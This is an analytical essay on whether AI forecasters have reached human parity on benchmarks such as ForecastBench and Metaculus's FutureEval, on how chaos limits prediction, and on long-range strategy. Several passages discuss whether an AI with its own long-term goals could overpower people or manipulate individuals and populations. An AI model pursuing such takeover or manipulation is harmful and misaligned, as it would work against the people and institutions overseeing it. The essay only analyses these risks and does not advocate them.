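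In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably closed the gap with superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models with automated searches for recent news. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

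Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for any AI. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores on those questions as they stood on 11 August. The adjusted score below is the forecaster's Brier score minus that of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, so a negative number means the forecaster beat the market. The index converts the adjusted score to a scale on which 100 is perfect.

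| Market questions only | Cassi's system | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Brier score | −0.0220 | −0.0173 |
| 95% interval | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |
| ForecastBench index | 76.6 | 75.6 |

Cassi's lead of 0.0047 is about a seventh of the width of either interval.

This comparison relies on little human data. As Dominus explains, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered different, later questions, so the benchmark judges each group against the market. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that this method becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

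Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally rely heavily on discussion and updating. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasts, but the objection is sound. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed to a bias in the opposite direction, since the benchmark compares a single AI forecast with the median of a crowd. The median is usually harder to beat than a typical member's forecast because many individual errors cancel out.

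### Fresh questions and a human team

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a test called FutureEval that avoids several of these problems. It chooses ten professional forecasters for their records on the site and gives them the same new questions as automated AI forecasters, or bots. The professionals have three days for each question and can read and discuss one another's forecasts, none of which the bots can see. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten bots that did best on other questions, also combined.

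On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team scores

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability).

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1 means about 1% less. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* give the averages for each tournament.

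| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (*p* = 0.935) |

The professionals have led every time, but in 2026 their lead was too small to distinguish from luck. They kept a larger advantage as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

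This is the best available test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the human side is a team of trained people working on current questions. AI probably helps them, too. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own studies and outside research, notes that professional forecasters also use language models. It cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, raised accuracy by 24 to 28%. The prediction holds so far, but the bot team rose from −20 to almost zero within about a year, and the table can't yet show whether it will stop at the human level or pass it.

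The results also came earlier than expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass the site's general community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that the second date extends a straight line through the scores of language models that all answer the same simple prompt. In May those models were still approaching the community's accuracy, and the best was about 16 points behind the professionals on a related scale. The more elaborate bots that drew level search repeatedly, combine several models and adjust the result, which the review estimates is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

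### Winning the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open forecasting contest with about fifty questions a season. The Hindustan Times reported that AIs came first, second and fifth in the season that ended on 5 September 2026, the first time an AI had won. Metaculus users had put the chance of this at 15% in July, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

The bots beat hundreds of people, but these were whoever chose to enter for a share of $5,000, not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewards whoever is closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news on every question all day, even if its judgement at any given moment is no better than a person's. In Telling the Future (2026), Robert de Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

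Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat four start-ups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million. Either luck accounts for much of the result in a contest of this size, or the companies' extra work adds little to what the language models already do.

### Profits from betting

The start-ups prefer to cite trading profits as evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, and a $100,000 portfolio run by FutureSearch gained 6% over about three months.

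Luck could account for even the larger sum. At fair odds, the chance of turning $35 into $1.94 million before going broke is at most 35 in 1.94 million, or about one in 55,000. If a million gamblers tried, up to about 18 would succeed on average without any skill, and we would hear about them. Preseen's result was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it reached the news partly because it was so extreme.

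Even if the profits reflect skill, they don't measure accuracy on hard questions. Astral Codex Ten points out that a bot can look for mistaken prices in hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours for each one. The developer told the blog that he could not repeat the feat because his AI had already taken the easy money. Skilled profits would show that a program could find some wrong market prices, but not how much better the best possible forecast would have been.

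### Why an equal score doesn't reveal the ceiling

Two forecasters can have the same score because neither can do better, or because they make similar mistakes. The second explanation is plausible for language models and human forecasters, since the models learned from human writing and use the same news. Chess programs were also level with grandmasters for a time in the 1990s, and much stronger play turned out to be possible.

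Splitting the Brier score into parts shows what is missing. Sort a forecaster's answers into groups by the probability stated. Let *w* be a group's share of all the questions, *f* the stated probability, *o* the share of events in the group that happened, and *b* the share that happened overall. Then

Brier score = Σ*w*(*f* − *o*)² − Σ*w*(*o* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The second is resolution, which is large when the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. The last term, the base uncertainty, depends only on the questions.

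The factory where 30% of the machines break down has a base uncertainty of 0.21. The table shows four forecasters at this factory, two of whom have seen the engineer's inspection.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 10% for every machine | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 30% for every machine | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Has the inspection, says 90% or 5% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
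| Has the inspection, says 100% or 0% | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.065 |

We can calculate all of these numbers from a forecaster's record. A large calibration error proves that the forecaster is below the ceiling, but we can't use the record to prove that a forecaster is at the ceiling, because it doesn't include the highest resolution that anyone could have achieved.

Bots have made calibration errors that can be corrected. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test that used a standard formula to adjust the probabilities in forecasts from two earlier tournaments, based on past results. The adjustment improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 without any new information about the events. This gain is almost as large as the superforecasters' margin over the market on ForecastBench, although the questions were different.

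If forecasters were near the limit, successive models should stop improving, even with more computation and better tools. Independent systems should also converge on the same well-calibrated probabilities, because none would be using information that the others had missed.

### Have the models stopped improving?

The bot team's score against the professionals changed by only one point between spring and summer 2026, far too little to distinguish from noise. A ceiling on accuracy would produce a stable score like this, but the evidence covers only two tournaments. Both sides may also have improved without changing the gap, if AI tools made the professionals more accurate.

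Metaculus's spring tournament also included 65 bots that used the same prompt with different language models or search tools. GPT-5.1 did best with 11.3 points, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 with 8.6 and the older o3 with 8.5. Each score is uncertain by about four points either way, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model forecasts best, but newer models weren't clearly better.

More computation did improve the forecasts. Metaculus ran eight models both normally and with more reasoning before the answer, and all eight scored higher with more reasoning. GPT-5.1's score rose from 4.6 to 11.3, which could not have happened if the normal version had already been near the limit.

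*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) makes the strongest claim of a plateau. It reports that in 25 rounds of ForecastBench, language models added almost no information to the market price, and larger models added no more than smaller ones. In the one round that included superforecasters, they added at least ten times as much as the models. If these findings are right, the models have reached a plateau well below the limit, since people with the same price did better. But the paper is an unreviewed preprint from a little-known group, and it appeared just before the July results.

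Dominus's figures partly support it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters appeared to beat it, and neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. So the typical model adds nothing to the market price, while the best specialised system may now add about as much as superforecasters do.

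De Neufville thinks AI forecasters are not close to their ceiling, because some of their faults are easy to fix. For example, they can't read some web pages that people can. The start-up Mantic gives its system paywalled data that other models can't reach. Better access adds information, so it can raise the ceiling as well as the score.

### Do independent systems agree?

Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial AI forecasters for the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in America would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10%. The agreement is striking, but it covers only one question, nobody will know the answer for years, and all three forecasts could share the same error.

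Many systems on ForecastBench agree with one another because their forecasts stay close to market prices. Participants see a recent market price with each question, and 77 of the 531 sets of forecasts that Dominus examined had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices. Good Judgment cites a correlation of 0.994 for GPT-4.5. Because these systems were all given the same prices, their forecasts are not independent, and their agreement is not evidence that they have reached the limit. Without the price, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the index, compared with 50 for answering 50% to every question. With the price, they scored 68.1, compared with 70.9 for copying it.

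Disagreement is more informative, because it puts a minimum on the removable error. If two systems give probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, the Brier score of their average is better than the average of their Brier scores by exactly

((*q*₁ − *q*₂)/2)²,

whatever happens. If one system says 60% and the other 80%, averaging gains 0.01. They can't both have been at the ceiling for the information they hold between them.

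In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The difference is within the noise, but it is what we would expect if the bots disagreed in useful ways. Bigger teams did worse because they included weak bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. Some builders add xAI's Grok to their mix because its errors are less like those of the other models, which suggests that the other models agree partly because they share many mistakes. The systems have therefore not converged as they would if they had reached a ceiling.

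### Forecasts over many years

All these contests cover short periods. The Metaculus Cup looks about four months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge when forecasting several years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

The evidence on people is limited too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups equally accurate overall. Deep subject knowledge and general forecasting skill helped about equally over three years, but this result again leaves open how much better a forecaster with both might do.

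Researchers could avoid the wait by testing models on past events, but a model trained on text about an event can't ignore that information when told to. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models instructed to ignore what they knew still had Brier scores 52% away from those of models without that knowledge. A fair test needs a model whose training data end before the events and a search tool that excludes later articles. The review casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because they relied on tests using past events.

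### Questions about what would happen if

Decision-makers usually want to know how an outcome depends on a choice. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's staff expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

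Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a recession that will last into next year, and the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning in a recession and a 40% chance otherwise. Suppose also that the winner has no effect on the economy. The probability of a recession next year is then 46% if the Democrats win and 13% if they lose. Both numbers are correct, but a voter would be wrong to conclude from them that electing the Democrats makes a recession more likely.

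Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to solve this problem with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to find the true probabilities and the effect of that decision. As in the Music Lab experiment, repeated runs from the same position would also directly show the ceiling on accuracy for a forecaster who knows only that position. However, the game is much simpler than the world, so AI forecasts that come close to the ceiling in Freeciv might not do so in politics.

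### Forecasting AI itself

Leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten. The blog's example is a forecast from earlier in the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, within the year.

Some experts see nothing wrong with the forecasters' method. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should still happen about one time in twenty, and advances in AI tend to happen together, so a long list of misses may amount to one large miss. Others suspect that the usual method fails for AI. Good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the details of the case, which works badly when the pace of change has no close precedent.

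Forecasts of when AI would match top human forecasters slightly support the second view. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute extended the linear trend in its scores and got November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The Institute announced in July 2026, four months before the central date, that AI had probably reached parity. The extrapolation was more accurate than Silver's judgement, so at least some of the uncertainty about AI progress was reducible.

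## Do long-range goals need long-range predictions?

The best AI forecasters now roughly match the best people on questions a few months ahead, and nobody knows whether either could do much better on questions several years ahead. Even if neither can, AI systems might still be much better than people at achieving goals that take several years, because predicting an outcome is a different task from bringing it about.

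### The engineer and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman argue that limits on prediction also limit the pursuit of distant goals. They compare an engineer with a chief executive. The engineer produces something that other people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a program that passes its tests, while the chief executive sets a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until the company has followed it for years.

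Barak and Edelman argue that a sophisticated model predicts the near future much better than a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be average. The model's error grows as it predicts further ahead, until it does no better than the rule. Applying the rule takes only modest ability, so extra intelligence brings no advantage beyond that point. Tetlock advised forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or too hard, and Barak and Edelman similarly expect ability to help most in a middle range.

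Barak and Edelman then imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and AI advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. They accept that someone may build an AI capable of long-term strategy, but they expect it to have little or no advantage over the human executive. For the same reason, they doubt that an AI with long-term goals of its own could overpower people who have AI tools.

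A chess program may sacrifice its queen when only a huge tree of moves and replies can justify the sacrifice. The tree is reliable because the rules of chess fix what can happen next. In business, one unexpected event can make most of such a tree worthless. Barak and Edelman doubt that a company's board would follow a strategy that nobody could explain to it.

AI Impacts accepts part of this argument but corrects one step. It agrees that each further increase in intelligence helps less as goals get more distant. But the best possible performance doesn't necessarily require less ability, because finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic world, and knowing when to use them, can be very difficult. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between people and a superintelligence may be smaller than many expect, but not close to zero, because people are also bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

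### Swedish army tests

Barak and Edelman use Swedish data as evidence about human leaders. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched men's occupations with their scores in army tests, which about 90% of Swedish men took at 18 or 19. The cognitive test measures skills such as problem solving and verbal and spatial reasoning. Scores run from 1 to 9, and two points are roughly one standard deviation.

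Doctors averaged 7.4, about 1.2 standard deviations above the population. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 (about 0.85 above), and members of parliament averaged 6.4 (about 0.7 above). Yet these company heads earned three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average.

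*Are CEOs born leaders?*, a study of similar army records by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, gives a more complicated picture. It examined 1.3 million men, including about 26,000 who had run a company, and grouped the companies by total assets in Swedish kronor (10 billion kronor is about $1.3 billion).

| Group | Cognitive score | Noncognitive score |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.15 | 5.09 |
| Company heads, under 100 million kronor | 6.02 | 6.14 |
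| Company heads, 100 million to 1 billion | 6.60 | 6.67 |
| Company heads, 1 to 10 billion | 6.84 | 6.93 |
| Company heads, over 10 billion | 7.16 | 7.36 |
| Lawyers | 6.66 | 6.13 |
| Engineers | 7.11 | 5.89 |
| Doctors | 7.49 | 6.37 |

Chief executives' cognitive scores rise steadily with company size, and the heads of the largest companies score about the same as engineers. This is a problem for an argument that contrasts the two groups. If intelligence mattered much less for long-range decisions, we might expect engineers to score clearly higher.

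The last column supports AI Impacts' objection that companies may be trading some intelligence for other traits, such as charisma. The noncognitive score comes from an interview in which a psychologist assesses qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Heads of the largest companies score far higher on this measure than any other profession in the table. When Adams and colleagues predicted who would run a company, noncognitive ability carried 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%.

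When several traits count, the people selected are less extreme on each one. If a company gives equal weight to two unrelated traits, a candidate three standard deviations above average on the combination will typically be only about 2.1 above average on each trait. So we would expect chief executives to average well below the top 0.1% in cognitive ability even if intelligence were very useful in the job.

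Barak and Edelman anticipate this objection. They agree that leadership takes more than intelligence, but they think AI's main advantage over people will be in processing information, which is roughly what cognitive tests measure. But an AI that matched a good executive's other abilities and processed information much better could still outperform that executive.

Some of the Swedish evidence does favour their view. For every head of a very large company, Adams and colleagues found more than 100 managers with a better combination of traits than the typical head of such a company. If more intelligence were enormously valuable at the top, companies could easily have found it. The traits also explained little of the difference in how executives ran their companies, though this was equally true of intelligence and noncognitive ability.

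None of these figures directly measures how much a company gains from having a more intelligent CEO. They also cover only the range of human ability, and the gap between doctors and the CEOs of the largest companies is about a sixth of a standard deviation, so we can't use them to predict the effect of a much larger difference.

### A better move one time in twenty

An AI strategist with only a small advantage might still win most of the time. Guinn's chess experiment in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* also measured how often the program Stockfish changed its preferred move when it searched twice as many positions. The move changed often in small searches, but beyond about half a million positions, each doubling changed it only about 5% of the time.

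Guinn treats this as evidence of diminishing returns, but concedes that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70% of games. The share of moves that changed also stayed near 5% as the search grew. Suppose each doubling of the search produced a player who beat the previous one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If we ignore draws and assume that the odds multiply, as they do in the chess rating system, ten doublings would produce a player with odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, against the original.

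That is probably too generous, because a different move isn't always a better one, and the improvement levelled off in Guinn's comparison with a much deeper search. But the calculation shows why a small change in decisions doesn't necessarily mean a small change in results.

Repetition makes a small advantage more reliable. If one company has a 55% chance of winning each contract against a rival, it has about an 82% chance of winning more than half of 100 independent contracts, and a 99.9% chance of winning more than half of 1,000. Gains can also compound. A company that grows 1% a month faster than a competitor of the same size will be 3.3 times as large after ten years.

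Sometimes a small advantage immediately decides the whole outcome. In Guinn's example, every client would prefer an accountant who finds 3% more in tax savings.

Luck doesn't average out over a single decision. A government with a 55% chance of winning a war has a 45% chance of losing, and it may not get another attempt. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore stronger for rare, irreversible decisions than for the many small ones that also shape a company's long-term results.

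### Holding a chaotic system in place

A driver watches the road and corrects the car's course before errors grow large, rather than planning every movement of the steering wheel before the journey. Many critics of the argument from chaos think that intelligent action works the same way, with feedback achieving much of what the argument's proponents attribute to prediction.

Feedback can work even in a chaotic system. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to keep such a system on a chosen path with small corrections. Their method relies on the fact that a chaotic system repeatedly comes close to paths that it would follow forever if it were exactly on them. These paths are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, so the system soon leaves them again. The method has four steps:

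1. Study the system's past behaviour to find one of these unstable repeating paths.
2. Measure how quickly errors grow near the path, and how a small change to some adjustable setting moves the system.
3. Wait until the system comes close to the path by itself.
4. Each time the system comes round, measure the remaining error and adjust the setting just enough to cancel it.

One example is Guinn's simple chaotic rule, which squares the current value and subtracts 1.9. The value −0.9663 repeats at every step, because its square is 0.9337 and subtracting 1.9 gives −0.9663 again. Near this value, each step multiplies an error by about −1.93, so the error almost doubles and changes sign.

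Suppose a controller can change the number 1.9 by up to 0.05. If the current error is *e* and the controller adds *c* to the 1.9, the next error is

−1.93*e* + *e*² − *c*.

Choosing *c* = −1.93*e* cancels the first term and leaves only *e*², which is tiny when *e* is small. The controller can do this whenever the error is below about 0.026, since a larger error would need a correction of more than 0.05. Until then, it waits for the chaotic motion to bring the value this close, which usually happens within a few hundred steps.

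The table starts from −0.95, an error of about 0.016.

| Step | Value without control | Number subtracted by the controller | Value with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.950 | | −0.9500 |
| 1 | −0.998 | 1.8685 | −0.9660 |
| 2 | −0.905 | 1.8995 | −0.9663 |
| 3 | −1.081 | 1.9000 | −0.9663 |
| 4 | −0.731 | 1.9000 | −0.9663 |
| 5 | −1.365 | 1.9000 | −0.9663 |
| 6 | −0.037 | 1.9000 | −0.9663 |

The controller can work with imperfect measurements. If the values are positions in metres and each measurement is accurate to a millimetre, a forecaster loses track of the system after about 20 steps. With the same measurements, the controller can keep the system within about two millimetres of the target indefinitely, because it only has to predict one step ahead at a time.

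Systems with more variables are harder to control, but the principle is the same. Errors usually grow in some directions and shrink in others, so the controller only has to cancel errors in the directions where they grow.

In the discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one commenter said chaotic systems are steerable because their sensitivity to small influences lets a weak push have a large effect. Another added that the steering must continue. Errors start growing again once the controller loses contact with the system.

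### Balancing a pendulum by shaking it

Some unstable systems can be controlled without measuring anything. A rigid pendulum standing upright on its pivot normally falls over at the slightest disturbance. If a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays upright and recovers from a gentle push. Physicists call this Kapitza's pendulum.

When the pendulum leans, the shaking alternately pushes it towards and away from upright. The pendulum leans slightly more when the push is towards upright, and a greater lean makes the push stronger. Averaged over a full cycle, the shaking therefore pushes the pendulum back up.

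For small, fast vibrations of a simple pendulum, this beats gravity when

*a*²*w*² > 2*gl*,

where *a* is how far the pivot moves either side of its middle position, *w* is the vibration rate in radians per second, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *l* is the pendulum's length. For a pendulum 20 cm long and a pivot that moves 1 cm each way, about 32 vibrations a second are enough. The motor doesn't respond to the pendulum's position at all, so speed and force have replaced both prediction and observation.

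### Where feedback fails

Feedback control needs frequent observation. In the example with millimetre measurements, a correction leaves an error of up to about 0.0019. If the controller then waits five steps before measuring again, the error can grow to about 0.05, twice what the controller can correct. More precise measurement can offset less frequent observation, but only to the limited extent the horizon formula allows.

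The response must also be fast. Fusion researchers use automatic systems to confine hot plasma because some of its instabilities grow within milliseconds, too fast for a human operator to correct. A government managing an economy can only respond slowly, because its statistics arrive weeks or months late and a change in taxes or interest rates takes even longer to have its full effect.

Finally, the controller needs enough influence over the right variables. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their actions daily as new uncertainty grew. Steering a hurricane would also take far more measurements and equipment than seeding a few clouds.

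Opponents make this harder. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out that a less intelligent opponent who observes and reacts faster can cancel the effects of a clever intervention. An opponent can also deliberately act at random, so that nobody can exploit a pattern in their behaviour.

These conditions limit how far feedback answers the argument of Barak and Edelman, who define a long-term strategy partly as one that nobody can evaluate confidently before carrying it out. If a ten-year strategy produces no useful evidence until its tenth year, feedback can't help. Most companies get some evidence sooner, from sales, costs and customers, and a system that interpreted this evidence better could adjust its strategy earlier. It might still be misled if early sales were a poor guide to the company's eventual success.

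### Acting without the forecast

Pinball players can keep the ball away from the places where it bounces unpredictably, so they don't have to control it there. Skilled players catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. Heninger thought that unpredictable bounces still limit how good a player can get. A critic replied that top players can keep a game going for days and are limited mainly by tiredness.

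There is still a limit to how far ahead anyone can predict a ball's path among the bumpers, but good players rarely need to. They do need part of the machine to be predictable. Heninger suspects that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back. A business rival has the same incentive to make an opponent's position less predictable.

Another approach is to choose a plan that works in many possible futures. People can't predict the weather a year ahead, but they build houses that keep out both rain and heat. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that a sensible user would ask a superintelligence for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

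Suppose a farmer can't tell whether next year will be wet or dry, and each is equally likely. One crop earns $12,000 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, for an average of $6,000. Another earns $7,000 either way. Without a forecast, the second crop is the better choice. With a perfect forecast, the farmer could plant the first crop in wet years and the second in dry ones, and earn $9,500 on average.

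Now suppose the farmer installs irrigation, so that the first crop earns $11,000 after water costs in any year. The farmer now earns more without a forecast than a perfect forecaster would earn without irrigation. A perfect forecast would still save $1,000 on water in wet years, but its average value has fallen from $2,500 a year to $500.

Irrigation makes the environment itself more predictable. Factories do the same with standard parts and controlled temperatures. AI Impacts notes that city planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly, which helps prevent chaotic changes. A pinball player allowed to alter the machine could use a magnet to guide the ball.

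All these methods have drawbacks. The safe crop earns less than the risky one in a wet year, and irrigation takes money, water and land. But inventing a better irrigation system or a sturdier house takes intelligence, so an AI could become much better at achieving long-range goals without predicting the weather any further ahead.

### Can AI steer people it can't simulate?

Most large plans depend on people. Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos in the brain may make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. According to AI Impacts, this would prevent an AI from simulating a particular person, trying thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the real person whichever worked best. AI Impacts thought the limit on manipulation might be fairly low, but it had not compared this idea with evidence of how well people can manipulate one another.

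Barak and Edelman are also sceptical. They point out that being much more intelligent than a dog doesn't help much in persuading it to give up a bone.

Recent evidence counts against a ceiling on persuasion close to human skill. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. At least on the tasks tested, AI could therefore persuade considerably better than expert humans without simulating a brain.

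Persuading a population doesn't require predicting any one person's response. Suppose a better appeal raises the share of people who donate from 10% to 15%. Among 10,000 people, that means about 500 more donations, even if nobody can say which 500 people changed their minds. In a conversation, each reply also shows which arguments are working.

Heninger and Johnson were mainly concerned with precise, long-term control of an individual, which is much harder than getting a donation, and their claim could still be true of that kind of control. One commenter on their essay suggested that if an AI needed continual contact to keep influencing someone, a retreat in the countryside might end its influence. That is speculative, but it follows the same logic as the controlled chaotic system, which drifts away once the corrections stop. It would offer little protection to people who use the AI every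 day.

### A long task can be predictable

Barak and Edelman give another reason to expect AI to struggle with distant goals. In reinforcement learning, if every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of reaching a success to learn from falls exponentially with the number of steps. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't go back a year and make a different decision.

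The same arithmetic applies when a trained system carries out a task. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, the system completes 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps only about 0.004% of the time. Cutting the mistake rate to 0.1% lets it complete 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, so a tenfold improvement in reliability lets the system complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. Forecasts of a chaotic system also get worse quickly, but a tenfold improvement in measurement extends them by only a fixed amount of time. A system that detects and corrects its mistakes can complete even longer tasks.

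*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) shows the difference by having language models run a simulated vending-machine business over a long period, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best model earned more on average than a human tester, but every model failed badly in some runs. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant activity, and they rarely recovered.

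Those models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the causes of their failures are more informative. Forgetting an order is a mistake in carrying out a plan. Better training, better records or a second system that checks the work could prevent it, even if the world stayed just as unpredictable. So AI's failures at long tasks aren't evidence that it has reached a limit set by chaos.

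Long time spans and unpredictability often go together, so they are easy to confuse. A pinball's path becomes unpredictable within seconds, but a mathematical research programme can last for decades without the rules of mathematics changing. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay gave the example of Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shapes of spaces. It was far from obvious that the outline would succeed until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Barak and Edelman classify a scientific paper as a short-term product, but the work behind it can require a very long plan.

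AI Impacts suggests that any measure of how far ahead a job requires planning should account for how chaotic or complex the job's setting is. Some parts of a chief executive's job, for example, are more predictable than others. Building a factory and training its staff may take five years but involve mostly familiar problems, which an AI could be much better than people at solving. Guessing which product customers will want when the factory opens may be nearly as hard for the AI as for anyone else, although it could design a factory that is easy to convert to other products.

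## How would these limits change the pace and end point of AI progress?

Fields of work differ in how much room they leave for AI to improve on people, just as the parts of a chief executive's job do. If the world limits AI, the limits will be uneven, and fast progress in one field will be weak evidence about progress in another.

### What progress has to wait for

In mathematics and much of programming, the problem statement contains everything that determines the answer. Proving a theorem, for example, requires no measurements. The obstacles are limited computing power and the lack of a good search method, so progress can be as fast as improvements in computers and algorithms allow.

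Research in biology and materials science usually requires physical measurements. A program can propose a million compounds overnight, but a laboratory still has to make some of them and test them. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers a thinker that speeds up while its surroundings don't. It has more time to think about each observation, but it also experiences a longer wait for the next one.

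Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of laboratory work and trials. AI that did the thinking instantly would save only two of those ten years. But if AI also chose better drugs to test, raising the success rate from one trial in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, although each would still take eight years.

Chaotic systems limit progress even where measurement is good. AI Impacts uses natural disasters to show that it isn't always obvious which systems are chaotic. Solar storms come from turbulence in the sun's atmosphere, so chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict them. The slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle might be chaotic too, but small errors in predicting it would probably take at least 100,000 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, including the difficulty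 of measuring what happens inside a fault. Volcanoes usually give warning signs, so forecasters can predict eruptions.

A field can also become easier to predict. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, points out that weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork before modern meteorology. The paper also reviews research on human expertise, which finds that experts perform well in weather forecasting, chess and accounting, and badly in stockbroking, intelligence analysis and parole decisions. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never find out. An AI that learns from outcomes would face the same shortage of feedback as the analysts, even if the events were quite predictable.

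### A year of progress in mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of maths problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

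The two scores come from slightly different tests. The original set had 50 problems, while the corrected set described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43. The correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but it can't explain most of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a perfect system could have scored 58%, and the best actual system scored 5%.

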